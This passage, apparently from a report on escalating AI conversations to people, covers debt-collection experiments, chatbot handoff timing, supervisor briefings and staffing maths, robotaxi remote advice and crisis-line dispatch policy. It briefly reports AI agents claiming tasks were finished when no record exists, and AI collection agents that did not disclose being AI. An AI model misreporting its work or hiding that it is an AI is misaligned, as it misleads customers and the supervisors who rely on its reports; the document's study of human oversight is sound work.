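Choi and colleagues tested whether any weak first call would do the same damage as one from an AI. First calls on weekends brought in 1.5 points less on the day than those on weekdays, and calls by inexperienced staff brought in 1.1 points less than those by experienced staff. Both gaps soon faded. The researchers treat this as suggestive evidence that contact with an AI is uniquely harmful, but they acknowledge that even their weaker human callers did far better than the AI. The sizes of the gaps support that caution, because the AI's lasting loss was about 8% of its first-day gap, and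 8% of the weekend gap would be 0.12 points, probably too little to detect.

Never replacing the AI was much worse than replacing it on day six. The lender left debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) with the AI permanently but had people handling slightly larger ones by day six. Choi and colleagues compared debts just above and below the limit and found that the AI-only cases were 9 points behind after a month and still about 5 points behind after a year. Most of the slightly larger debts had also started with the AI, so this comes close to comparing a late takeover with none.

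The sizes of these effects may not carry over to customer service today. The calls date from 2021 and 2022, and the AI sorted borrowers' replies into seven categories with prepared responses. Human callers also phoned more often, making 29% more calls on the first day. Much of their advantage seems to have come from pressing borrowers to promise to pay, and a customer asking for a refund doesn't need that pressure. The share of borrowers who promised to pay in the first answered call was 21 percentage points higher with human callers, and borrowers were more likely to keep a promise made to a person.

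A better AI didn't increase the total collected either. When the lender upgraded the software in autumn 2021, the AI collected 3 points more by the fifth day, but the human callers then collected 3 points less on the sixth, apparently because the borrowers who were easier to collect from had already paid.

*Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* describes two other randomised experiments in loan collection, in which AI agents instead outperformed human workers by 49% to 94% when they displayed emotion that suited the situation. The firm didn't disclose that these agents were AI, whereas the borrowers in Choi and colleagues' experiment could easily hear that they were talking to a machine. The lasting loss may therefore depend both on how well the AI performs and on whether people recognise that it is an AI.

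### Offering a person before the AI fails

An operator can also mention early that a person is available and let the customer decide whether to switch. In *Chatbots and service failure*, Huang and Dootson (2022) found that customers whom a chatbot had failed were more likely to become aggressive if they heard about the human employee only after the failure. *Chatbots cost-effective but can create customer fury*, a summary from Dootson's university, QUT in Australia, attributes this to emotion-focused coping, which means dealing with the feelings a problem causes instead of the problem itself. Dootson therefore advises companies to mention the option near the start of the chatbot's script.

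For customers who felt they were taking a very active part in the service, the early offer instead made aggression more likely. Dootson suggests that these customers value the relationship and want to deal with a person, so an early offer shows them that the company has staff available but didn't think they were worth a staff member's time from the start.

If that explanation is right, the offence comes from having to go through the chatbot first. Letting customers choose between the chatbot and a person at the start might avoid it, but rewording the offer might not. An operator can't see how involved a customer feels, and long messages or unprompted screenshots would be only a rough guide. The operator would need to test both versions of the script on its own customers and look at the most engaged ones separately, because an average improvement could hide the harm to them.

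### The wait after the AI has failed

Even a well-timed escalation comes late for the customer if it leads to a long queue. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) found in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* that customers who expect such a queue may avoid the AI altogether. In their survey of 400 people about recent customer service experiences, chatbots had resolved 34% to 42% of requests, compared with 79% to 87% for live agents, but more than three quarters of chatbot users had waited less than a minute.

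In their online experiments, participants chose repeatedly between two routes. They could queue for an agent who always solved the problem, or start immediately with a chatbot and queue for an agent only if it failed. Each participant had to sit through three of their choices in real time. Suppose the chatbot takes 20 seconds and fails half the time, and the queue and the agent take 20 seconds each. The chatbot route then takes 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40 seconds on average, the same as queuing for the agent from the start. If customers can skip the queue after the chatbot fails, the average falls to 30 seconds.

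Participants chose the chatbot more often when the queue after a failure was shorter, but still less often than the average times justified. This was partly because they disliked being transferred. In one version, Kagan and colleagues removed every mention of chatbots and agents and offered two routes, one of which always had two stages. Participants chose the two-stage route only about 4.4 times out of 11, but would have chosen it 5.5 times if they had preferred the faster route.

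Participants had no general dislike of chatbots. When both routes had the same steps and chances of success, and only the label on the first server differed, 51 of 100 participants chose the chatbot and 49 chose the human. In the main experiment, however, the chatbot label did put people off when the waits were longer. An operator that wants customers to accept the AI may therefore gain more by speeding up the transfer than by making the AI seem human.

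When waits were short, participants also chose a chatbot more often if it admitted when it couldn't solve a problem than if it always proposed a solution, right or wrong. With longer waits, this made no clear difference, but telling people the average time for each route raised use of the chatbot by up to 20 percentage points.

Kagan and colleagues used participants' choices to simulate a call centre that cut the queue by a tenth for customers whom the chatbot had failed. They estimated that this could reduce staffing costs by 11.5% to 14.7%, because more customers would try the chatbot first. The simulation was based on waits of seconds and invented requests. The experiments also measured which route people chose beforehand, not how they felt after a takeover.

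Once a person has taken over, very fast replies can make customers suspect that they are still talking to the bot. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute describes research that found this in chats passed from a failed bot to a human agent who had AI assistance. Slower replies improved customers' mood. This finding concerns the pace of replies after the handover, so it doesn't justify making customers wait longer for a person.

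## Getting a prepared person into the conversation

A well-timed escalation can still go wrong if the AI keeps talking, a half-finished payment goes out twice, or the supervisor asks the customer to start again. To prevent this, the operator has to stop the AI, settle any actions under way, and brief the supervisor. The supervisor then sends a first message, takes responsibility for the case, and either closes it or hands it back.

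### Stopping the AI

The operator can silence the AI as soon as the escalation arrives or keep it talking until the supervisor is ready. Silencing it immediately is better when its next message could do harm, for instance by promising a refund that the contract doesn't allow. Otherwise the AI can use the wait to collect information the supervisor will need. One customer service expert whom Poser, Singh and Bittner consulted for *Hybrid Service Recovery* wanted customers who ask for a person to give a minimum of information first, such as a case number. Keeping the AI in the conversation this way is roughly equivalent to the warm transfers that crisis lines use.

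In a typical failure, the AI is composing a reply when the supervisor joins, and the reply appears below the supervisor's first message, perhaps contradicting it. A pause button doesn't prevent this if the software has already queued the reply. A safer design assigns each conversation to either the AI or one named person, and checks that assignment immediately before sending any message or running any tool. The system should still record the user's messages during the pause, because one of them may contain the missing fact.

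### Actions already under way

Whether to abort an action, finish it or undo it depends on how far it has got. Suppose the AI is issuing a refund when the supervisor steps in. Until the request goes to the payment provider, the software can abort it. Once the provider has the request, cutting off the AI may only prevent the operator from learning the result, so it is usually better to let the request finish and record the result. After the money has moved, undoing the refund means charging the customer again, which they may dispute.

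A supervisor who sees no refund on the screen may assume that it failed, issue another, and pay the customer twice. Many payment systems ignore a repeated request that has the same identifying key, but a refund that the supervisor enters as a new request gets a new key. The supervisor's tools should therefore block a second refund on the same order until the payment provider confirms whether the first went through. Someone also has to keep or withdraw any promise the AI has made, such as that a courier will come tomorrow.

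The operator also has to plan for when nobody answers the escalation. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told US Senator Edward Markey that Aurora's driverless trucks carry out a safe manoeuvre in that case, such as pulling off the freeway. The equivalent in a chat is to leave no action pending, save the case, and tell the customer when someone will get back to them.

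### What the briefing should hold

Poser and colleagues, at the University of Hamburg, interviewed six people who handled customer enquiries or developed chatbots. They combined the answers with earlier research into five design principles, built a scripted demonstration, and showed it to five more experts. Beside the chat, the demonstration displayed:

- who the customer was, or which product the enquiry concerned
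- the category and content of the enquiry
- how many attempts the chatbot had made
- a recommendation for continuing
- keywords and the conversation itself
- past database entries about the customer or product

Most of the experts considered the first two items the most important, and two particularly praised the keyword summary. Some people interviewed earlier also wanted the system to warn staff shortly before a handover so they could prepare. Poser and colleagues left the design of that warning to later research.

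Their study doesn't show that a summary can replace the transcript. The experts saw both together, none of them took over a real case, and nobody measured their speed or mistakes. Poser (2023) acknowledges in *Hybrid Service Delivery* that the wider research programme's evaluations also had limits, since they covered only a few companies and used simulated customers.

The summary is also hard to trust because the AI that writes it has often just misunderstood the case. In the Taobao refund chat, the AI might well have written that the customer had asked about a refund and that the refund had gone through. Both statements would have been true, but the supervisor would not have learned about the missing 55. The false successes that Advani found would do more damage because the summary would report a job as finished when the database has no record of it.

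Parts of the briefing should therefore come from somewhere other than the AI. The customer's statement of the problem can appear word for word. The system log can supply the actions, their results and anything still pending, and the monitor can supply the reason for the escalation. The AI's summary and recommendation can follow, labelled as such, with each claim linked to the message it came from. Reading the transcript of a short chat may take less time than checking a summary against it, but after an hour of technical support the summary is more useful, mainly as an index to the transcript.

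*Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) proposes a similar package for software agents: the full log, the original request, partial results, the state of the task and an explanation of what triggered the handoff. Xu's experiment provides almost no evidence that the package helps. Adding a monitor raised the success rate from 75.8% to 83.6%, but handoffs can't explain the rise, because only three of the 517 monitored runs led to one, and only one of those three succeeded.

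### From the first message to the last

A supervisor who opens with "How can I help?" signals to the customer that the conversation so far was wasted. Restating the problem ("You paid 653 and got 598 back") takes one line and lets the customer correct a bad briefing before the supervisor acts on it. A supervisor who is still reading can ask for a moment, as the Taobao worker did. Operators that reward a fast first reply should expect supervisors to send empty greetings just to meet the target. Whether the message should also say that a person has joined is a separate decision.

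The software can assign the case to a supervisor automatically or wait for one to accept it. Automatic assignment is quicker, but the case may go to someone who has left their desk, so the customer gets no reply even though the log shows an owner. Requiring acceptance within a time limit, after which the case moves to someone else, reduces that risk. The supervisor who accepts the case should also take responsibility for the AI's earlier promises, since the customer has been dealing with one company throughout. The supervisor also needs the authority to fix the problem, or they will have to transfer the customer again.

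At the end of a takeover, the supervisor can finish the case or return the conversation to the AI for something routine, such as confirming an address. Finishing takes more staff time but leaves one person answerable for the result. The usual mistake when finishing is to close the case before checking that the remedy worked. Handing back goes wrong when the AI resumes from where it stopped and repeats the answer that caused the takeover, or restarts a payment the supervisor cancelled, so the AI also needs a briefing on what the supervisor agreed, what they changed and what it must not reopen. If tests show that the AI doesn't reliably follow such notes, supervisors should finish the cases they take over.

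### Why watching is poor preparation

A supervisor who has had the conversation open all along still needs a briefing. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied the operators of automated industrial plants, explained why in *Ironies of Automation*. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. People also understand the state of a process largely by working on it. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Skills also fade without practice, and the person usually has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than the ordinary work.

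All of this applies to chats. A supervisor with three fluent conversations on screen sees little reason to step in and can easily miss a polite answer to the wrong question. Feng and colleagues warn of the same lapse in attention among users who must watch their software agents perform sensitive steps. If the AI handles all the easy cases, new supervisors also never get to learn on them.

According to a letter to Markey from Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, its remote staff wait in a pool until a vehicle requests help, usually deal with the request in seconds, and return to the pool. They don't have to watch the vehicles, which avoids the attention problem but relies on the AI to recognise that it needs help. On Taobao, supervisors initiated 19% of takeovers themselves, and these would not have happened in a system that only answers requests.

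Practice is easier to arrange. Supervisors can answer some customers from start to finish, as the Taobao workers did. Waymo trains its staff on recordings of real events and recertifies them every six months. A chat operator could replay old conversations up to the point of escalation and have supervisors write the next message.

### Seconds at the wheel, minutes in a chat

*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to resume control. Drivers were slower when holding a device or doing a task that took their eyes off the road. They were faster in urgent situations, after a warning by sound or vibration, and when they had already taken over once in the experiment.

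These times mostly measure a first response, such as braking or turning the wheel, and drivers take longer to regain good control. In the simulator study *Transition to Manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering.

The findings support giving supervisors audible alerts and regular practice, but drivers' takeover times don't apply to supervisors. A driver can see most of what they need through the windscreen, while a supervisor has to read the chat history first. At 240 words a minute, a 500-word chat takes about two minutes to read, and the supervisor may still have to look up the order and find out what the AI did outside the chat.

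A chat can usually wait longer than a car at speed, which needs a driver within seconds. A customer who isn't in danger can be told that someone is checking, so supervisors can read before they act, and operators should give them time to do so. Operators can measure how long this takes by recording the time from acceptance to the first message that moves the case forward, as well as the time to the first greeting.

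### Advising the AI instead of replacing it

Remote staff at robotaxi companies give the vehicle advice and are rarely allowed to drive it. The vehicle's software decides whether and how to follow the advice. When a Waymo vehicle meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to someone certified for that type of request and continues to drive or wait in the meantime. The person may answer or suggest a path around an obstacle, which the vehicle can reject. Waymo says the vehicle resolves most requests itself before an answer arrives.

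Tesla's letter describes an exception in which its staff can drive a vehicle directly as a last resort. They can take control only when the vehicle is moving at 2 mph or less, and they cannot exceed 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff make a stopped vehicle move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but by February 2026 they had used it only in training.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff are on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one person for every 43 vehicles. The fleet provides 400,000 rides a week, which averages about 34 an hour for each person on duty, or less than two minutes of staff time per ride. The true ratio for routine advice is uncertain, because not every vehicle is on the road at once and the 70 include a team that handles collisions and talks to the police.

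The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. An operator would need that figure to judge these numbers, because whether one person is enough for 43 vehicles depends on how often requests come in.

Advice takes less time than a takeover, but it depends on the AI sending the right question and the person answering it correctly. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children. According to preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, the vehicle sent remote staff a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A staff member in Michigan answered "No", and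 the vehicle drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

The vehicle had acted correctly until it received advice. Waymo's software can reject unsafe suggestions, but it had requested advice because it was uncertain, so it may have had little basis for rejecting the answer. A second check is least reliable when the person and the AI are both judging the same unclear scene. Markey's office treats the incident as evidence against the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

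In a chat, a supervisor advising the AI can also correctly answer an unhelpful question. If the Taobao AI had asked a supervisor whether the refund had gone through, the supervisor would have said yes, and the customer would still have been 55 short. A supervisor who read the conversation and could give free-form instructions might have told the AI to look for a fee outside the refund. Advice therefore works best when the AI understands the problem but lacks one fact or approval. When the AI has misunderstood the problem, or the customer no longer wants to deal with it, the supervisor should take over.

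### How many supervisors to have ready

Operators can estimate waits with the Erlang C formula, which comes from the study of telephone traffic. It assumes that requests arrive at random, each staff member handles one at a time, and everyone in the queue stays until somebody is free.

Suppose an operator has 60 takeovers an hour and each takes 8 minutes. That makes 480 minutes of work an hour, enough to occupy eight people completely. With only eight supervisors, the queue would keep growing, because takeovers come in bursts and supervisors can't use a lull to get ahead on the next burst.

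With more than eight supervisors, the formula gives the chance that all of them are busy when a new case arrives. The average wait is that chance multiplied by the handling time and divided by the number of supervisors beyond eight. With ten supervisors, the chance is 41%, so the average wait is 0.41 × 8 ÷ 2 = 1.64 minutes, or 98 seconds.

| Supervisors | Users who have to wait | Average wait, all users | Users who wait over 2 minutes |
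|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 65% | 5 min 14 s | 51% |
| 10 | 41% | 98 s | 25% |
| 11 | 24% | 39 s | 12% |
| 12 | 14% | 17 s | 5% |

The average wait across all users is misleading. With ten supervisors, most users get one immediately, but those who have to queue wait four minutes on average.

When supervisors are almost all busy, small increases in workload can make waits much longer. If poor briefings add one minute to each takeover, the average wait with ten supervisors rises from 98 seconds to six minutes. If a stricter threshold produces 66 takeovers an hour instead of 60, the average wait rises to about four minutes. The penalty for a takeover in the threshold formula is therefore higher at busy times, since each extra case delays everyone behind it. Dividing the team also lengthens waits. The average is 17 seconds with twelve supervisors in one pool, but 68 seconds with two separate teams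 of six, each with half the cases.

Advice needs far fewer people than full takeover. If each of the 60 requests took 30 seconds, two supervisors could keep the average wait to about two seconds. Each request that turns into a full takeover reduces that saving.

These are numbers of people ready to answer, so more people must be scheduled to allow for breaks. May Mobility's letter describes shifts of eight and a quarter hours, including 80 minutes of breaks, for the staff who advise its driverless vehicles. On that schedule, keeping 12 people available takes 15 on shift. The formula also needs adjusting for supervisors who handle several chats at once, and it overstates the wait when users give up and leave, which is still a poor outcome for the operator.

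Its most dangerous assumption is that requests are independent. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's vehicles treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog and slowed the replies. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 of the vehicles stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, and that at least 63 had to be retrieved by hand. One ambulance was delayed for 40 minutes.

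A payment outage could do the same to a chat service, with thousands of customers asking the same question and the AI escalating every one. The operator can't afford to keep enough staff on shift for that, so it needs a way to rank cases by urgency and a way for one supervisor to approve an answer that the AI can give to everyone affected.

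## When the user may be in danger

The most urgent conversations are those in which someone may be about to kill themselves or attack another person. Someone may die if the operator waits, but a heavy-handed response can also do harm, and the user may not want help. Crisis lines have faced this problem for much longer than AI operators have. The best figures come from the 988 Lifeline, a US network of more than 200 independent centres that people in distress can call, text or message online. Its counsellors are human from the start, so its figures are a limited guide to takeovers from an AI.

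### How counsellors judge danger

988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to find out in every conversation whether the person has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves that day. A supplemental guide, 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, recommends asking within about five minutes, or within the first five to seven messages of a text conversation.

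If the person has had suicidal thoughts, the counsellor assesses their desire to die, their intent, their capability to act and the "buffers" that protect them. If the person has already harmed themselves, the counsellor must first find out whether a suicide attempt is in progress. The risk is imminent when the counsellor believes the person is likely to kill or seriously harm themselves very soon unless somebody acts.

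That definition leaves a lot to judgement. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024), a white paper from the non-profit that runs the network, acknowledges that two counsellors may assess the same situation differently. It also cites an argument that suicide risk can change from minute to minute, which would make any prediction of an imminent suicide unreliable.

A monitor that only reads an AI conversation has less information than a counsellor who can ask questions. But the AI can ask users directly whether they are suicidal, which is an easy way to distinguish real risk from a figure of speech such as "this tax form is killing me". A user who fears the consequences may still answer no.

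### Keeping the caller on the line

Washington State tested warm transfers from 911, the emergency number, to 988. When a 911 call handler thought a caller needed a counsellor more than the police, the handler offered a transfer. If the caller accepted, the handler phoned a 988 centre with the caller still on the line, and told the counsellor the caller's name, the nature of the crisis and what had happened so far.

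The Washington State Department of Health's *Mental Health Crisis Call Diversion Initiative* (2025) reports 4,784 transfers from 911 to counsellors between February and December 2024. Counsellors sent 68 of them (1.42%) back, either because the call should have stayed with 911 or because the crisis had escalated. The 1.42% leaves out callers who refused the transfer, dropped calls, and calls that 911 couldn't transfer because the counsellors were busy, so it is not a full failure rate.

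In a survey of 97 staff, 42% of respondents had met logistical problems, such as dropped calls or important details that never reached the counsellor, and 23% reported occasional difficulties with the transfers themselves. The survey does not show how often these problems occurred. Counsellors at one centre received the details only by voice, while those at another also got an emailed report, which sometimes failed to arrive. An operator can reduce the damage when one channel fails by sending the essential facts by both voice and email.

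Offering mental health support can also upset people. In the survey, 71% of staff believed that some callers felt stigmatised by the suggestion that they needed it. A customer who is furious about a refund may react the same way if an AI says it is bringing in a crisis counsellor.

Some local phone systems can't make the transfer, and callers there have to hang up, according to MindSite News' *Chicago Research Team Working to Help 988 and 911 Work Better Together*. Cal OES, California's emergency services office, advises 911 dispatchers to tell callers that they can contact 988 directly if they are cut off. An AI could similarly give the user a number before attempting a transfer, in case the connection is lost.

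Washington's figures are also of limited use to AI operators because its callers were moving to a gentler service than the one they had phoned. A user whom an AI passes to a crisis team may be more likely to refuse the transfer, because the team can send the police.

### Sending help without consent

Under the 988 policy, counsellors first try to involve the person in their own safety and use the least invasive measure that will work. They may request emergency services without consent only as a last resort, when a person at imminent risk remains unwilling or unable to act for their own safety, or when an attempt is already in progress. In those cases they must make the request.

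Counsellors must be able to consult a senior colleague at any hour, and should ideally get that colleague's approval before requesting a dispatch. The centre must then check that responders reached the person. It also reviews every dispatch, ideally within 72 hours, and considers whether something less invasive would have worked. An operator whose staff can call the police could adopt all these checks.

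Sending help also requires knowing where the person is. CBS News reports that counsellors can't see a caller's exact location and that in rare situations they ask a 911 dispatcher to try to find it. A chat operator with only a user's email address may be no better able to locate them.

Drapeau's main data set covers fiscal years 2020 to 2023. Its centres sent emergency services on 38,759 of 1,968,317 calls, or 2.0%. They sent help without consent on 16,402 calls, about one in 120 of all calls, and with consent on 16,779. On the remaining 5,578, responders couldn't find the person.

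In this data set, callers had consented to 43% of all dispatches and to 51% of those in which responders found them. The 988 Lifeline tells the public that over half of dispatches have the caller's consent, which is true here only if dispatches in which responders couldn't find the caller are left out.

The overall rate is also a poor guide to what happens to someone in acute danger. At the same centres, the number of dispatches without consent equalled 24.8% of the number of calls at imminent risk. This percentage is approximate because the centres recorded the two separately, but an earlier study that Drapeau describes found 24.6% among 491 such calls.

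Centres have varied widely in how often they send emergency services. In a 2007 sample from four centres, one sent them on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%. Different callers may explain some of that gap, but according to the Lifeline's 2010 policy, which Drapeau cites, the centres differed substantially in how they defined imminent risk or helped people facing it.

Counsellors have also done too little. Researchers who listened to crisis calls in 2003 and 2004 heard 33 in which a suicide attempt was in progress. Counsellors sent emergency services in six cases and took no rescue action in ten. Those findings prompted the Lifeline to write its guidelines on imminent risk.

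### Does the possibility of police keep people away?

*Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* (Ueda, Heflin and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,894 US adults aged 18 to 50, with extra recruitment from racial minorities. About half worried that contacting 988 would bring the police (49.6%) or lead to a forced hospital stay (47.7%). Both fears are far out of proportion to how often these outcomes occur across all calls, but less so for calls involving imminent risk.

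People who had thought about suicide in the past year were less willing than others to use 988 (58% versus 74% said they were likely to). Their odds of being willing were about half as high after adjustment for other characteristics. They were also more likely to have at least one concern about the service (95% versus 86%).

This fits the claim that fear of intervention deters the people who most need the line, but doesn't establish it. Suicidal people may be reluctant to call for other reasons, such as hopelessness or a bad experience with an earlier call. The survey also measured intentions at only one point in time, and the most common concern was being charged for the call.

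Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) uses help-seekers' accounts to argue for ending all intervention without consent. The organisation's page *Safe Hotlines for Crisis Callers* argues that such interventions reduce trust in hotlines, traumatise people and sometimes end in death, and that most callers are not clearly told about them. These accounts are good evidence that the harm occurs, but they can't show how common it is or how many people stay silent because of it. Testing that would require comparing what callers disclose under different policies, which neither the survey nor the accounts do.

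The Lifeline argues for intervening partly because suicidal people are typically ambivalent about dying. Vibrant Emotional Health, which runs the network, cites research to this effect in *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention* (2022), a statement about calling in the police. If they are ambivalent, refusing help during a crisis may not reflect what they want over a lifetime, and a death, unlike a bad hospital stay, can't be remedied. Vibrant concedes that involuntary hospitalisation can do harm and that there are doubts about how well a police response prevents suicide.

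Evidence that crisis lines save lives is stronger for talking to callers than for sending the police. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 suicidal callers, on average 13 days after their calls, and 88.1% said the call had stopped them from killing themselves. Callers were more likely to rate the call as effective if they felt the counsellor had connected with them, worked with them on the problem and attended to their safety. Counsellors didn't invite callers who needed emergency services, and only 437 of the 1,169 people invited completed an interview. The result supports putting a skilled person into the conversation, but it can't show whether callers who were sent help against their will were later glad of it.

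A centre can keep such interventions and tell callers how it uses them. In a 2023 survey of counsellors, CrisisCrowd recommends national standards so that the public knows what to expect. It also notes that some centres have trained counsellors for decades to disclose interventions safely. An AI operator can explain its policy more easily than a phone line, since it can state before the conversation starts who may read the messages and when it would contact someone else. Some users will then say less, but they would have more reason to feel betrayed if they first learned of the policy when police came to their door.

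### Trials with a clinician watching

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest medical equivalent to a monitored service chat. Patients at a Boston primary care clinic typed their symptoms to AMIE, Google's diagnostic AI, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A doctor, out of the patient's sight, watched every conversation on a shared screen in a video call and talked to the patient as soon as the chat ended.

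The doctors had to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or others
- significant distress caused by the conversation with the AI
- potential for clinical harm, in the doctor's judgement
- a request from the patient to end the session

The doctors stopped none of the 100 completed conversations. Three times, a doctor spoke to the patient during or at the end of the chat: once to check symptoms and rule out an emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's description of a past operation as upcoming. Each time, a short remark was enough, and the doctor did not take over.

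With no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%, which would mean 3,000 stops in a service with 100,000 conversations. The patients were also at low risk. Clinic staff had already judged that they didn't need emergency care, and the study excluded mental health complaints, though one patient turned out during the chat to want to discuss a mental health problem. AMIE's record is therefore weak evidence about suicidal users. Other operators could still reasonably start with the four criteria and with the team's schedule, which included a pause after the first ten patients to check that the supervision was working.

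In the pilot described in *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, therapists could monitor students' exchanges with a therapy chatbot and receive alerts about harmful content, but no alerts occurred. According to the same paper, Heinz and colleagues recorded no adverse events in their trial of Therabot, another therapy chatbot. A trial may have no adverse events because staff contacted users at risk or corrected bad advice in time. Operators should therefore judge a supervised chatbot by how often and why staff intervened, as well as by how its users fared.

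A large service could not afford either arrangement. AMIE needed one doctor for each conversation, so an operator with 100,000 conversations has to let software choose which ones a person sees.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose 100 of those 100,000 conversations involve a real emergency. A detector with 95% sensitivity catches 95 of them and misses five. If its specificity is 98%, it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,900 conversations, or 1,998. Only 95 of its 2,093 alarms, about one in 22, are real.

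The detector looks poor because emergencies are rare in a general service. By Drapeau's figures, about 3.4% of calls to crisis centres involved a caller at imminent risk, and at that rate most of the same detector's alerts would be correct. The table shows both settings and a better detector for the general service.

| Per 100,000 conversations | General service | General service, 99.8% specificity | Crisis line |
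|---|---|---|---|
| Real emergencies | 100 | 100 | 3,364 |
| Emergencies flagged | 95 | 95 | 3,196 |
| False alarms | 1,998 | 200 | 1,933 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 4.5% | 32% | 62% |

A crisis counsellor's readiness to act on a warning sign therefore doesn't transfer to a shop's chat window or a homework helper, even if the user types the same words.

If the 100,000 conversations take place in one day and each alarm takes ten minutes to review, the reviewers have 349 hours of work, 333 of them on false alarms. By the Erlang C formula, with alarms spread evenly over the day, 20 reviewers on duty around the clock would keep the average wait to about 14 seconds. With 99.8% specificity, five reviewers could keep the wait about as short. Raising the sensitivity from 95% to 99% instead would find four more emergencies and leave the workload almost unchanged. Both improvements are worth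 having, but only the higher specificity makes quick human review affordable.

A reviewer who has dismissed 21 false alarms in a row may dismiss the next alarm too quickly. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* reports a small trial in which 8% of participants set off an alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and did not need to contact anyone. A reviewer in such a service could go months without seeing a real case. Operators can mix in realistic test cases to keep reviewers attentive and to measure how many they miss.

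The harm to the 1,998 users who set off false alarms depends on the response. They might include a novelist working on a dark chapter, a nurse with a question about overdoses, and a bereaved person wanting to talk about someone else's death. Asking whether they are safe takes a few seconds of their time. A stranger joining the chat may embarrass them, and a police visit could frighten or endanger them.

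With 21 false alarms for every real one, responding to every alarm in the same way is worthwhile only if the benefit in a real emergency is more than about 21 times the harm in a false alarm. Giving the user a hotline number easily meets that condition. Sending the police on the basis of an alarm alone probably doesn't, because a visit can do serious harm and may not prevent the death.

A second check can raise the share of flagged cases that are real. Suppose reviewers ask each user directly, then clear 95% of the false alarms but also 10% of the real emergencies. About 86 real emergencies and 100 false alarms would remain, so nearly half of the remaining cases would be real, but nine or ten more emergencies would be missed. The check works this well only if it adds information, such as the user's answer or the earlier conversation. A reviewer who sees only the flagged sentence may be misled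 by the same words that misled the detector.

### What a general chatbot can do

The operator of a general chatbot can show a hotline number, switch the conversation to another model, alert someone the user has chosen, send the chat to a human reviewer, or tell the police. The other steps are all more intrusive than showing a number, and only human review gives the operator a person who could take over the conversation.

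**Showing a hotline number** is quick, private and nearly harmless when the alarm is false. But without a warm transfer, a distressed person has to start again with a stranger, and many suicidal people are reluctant to call. Some who call won't get through. *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the hotline 988 answered about 90% of calls in September 2025, with state rates ranging from about 57% to 100%. Unanswered calls include calls from people who changed their minds.

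The wait for a counsellor depends on whether the user calls, texts or chats online. Between July 2022 and September 2025, the monthly average wait was 31 to 39 seconds for calls, 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes for texts, and 27 seconds to more than 4 minutes for online chats. Someone who has been typing to a chatbot may prefer to text, and would then risk the longest wait. The chatbot should therefore keep talking until the user confirms that a counsellor has answered. It could also offer to draft a first message to the counsellor, so the user doesn't have to explain everything again.

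**Switching to a model that handles crises better** avoids that break and needs no staff, so it may be the best immediate response when the evidence of danger is weak, provided tests show that the second model is better. It can't bring physical help, though, and a sudden change of tone may make the user feel rejected.

**Alerting a contact the user has chosen** comes closest to advance consent. The 988 guide asks counsellors to find out whether a person has a psychiatric advance directive, a legal document that records how they want to be treated in a crisis. Naming a contact while well serves a similar purpose. A friend can also stay with the person or remove something dangerous from the house, which a chatbot cannot do.

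However, the contact may be asleep, may panic, or may have become part of the problem since the user named them. They may also call emergency services. In 2021, 988 centres recorded 4,649 calls from people worried about someone at imminent risk. According to Drapeau, 48% of these calls involved emergency services, and help was sent without the person's consent more often (28%) than with it (16%). When users choose a contact, the operator should tell them that the contact may call emergency services, and should let them change their choice later.

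**Human review** can filter out most false alarms before anyone outside the conversation hears about them. A reviewer who can also join the chat could ask the questions that a crisis counsellor would. The drawbacks are cost, loss of privacy for every user the detector wrongly flags, and delay. The wellness trial's two-hour limit would be much too slow for a suicide attempt in progress, so review can't replace an immediate response from the AI. Reviewers also need options besides closing the account, which may cut off the user's last conversation and the chance to learn more.

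**Telling the police** is the only one of these responses that can stop someone who wants no help, but it is also the hardest to undo. For suicidal users, a sensible minimum is the 988 rule, which requires that a trained person has judged the danger to be imminent and that less invasive measures have failed or there is no time for them. The chatbot's operator should be slower than a crisis line to conclude from text alone that these conditions are met, because the operator's alarms are false much more often.

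### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

When the user threatens somebody else, the argument from consent is much weaker, because the potential victims are not in the conversation, haven't agreed to anything, and can't protect themselves from a danger they don't know about.

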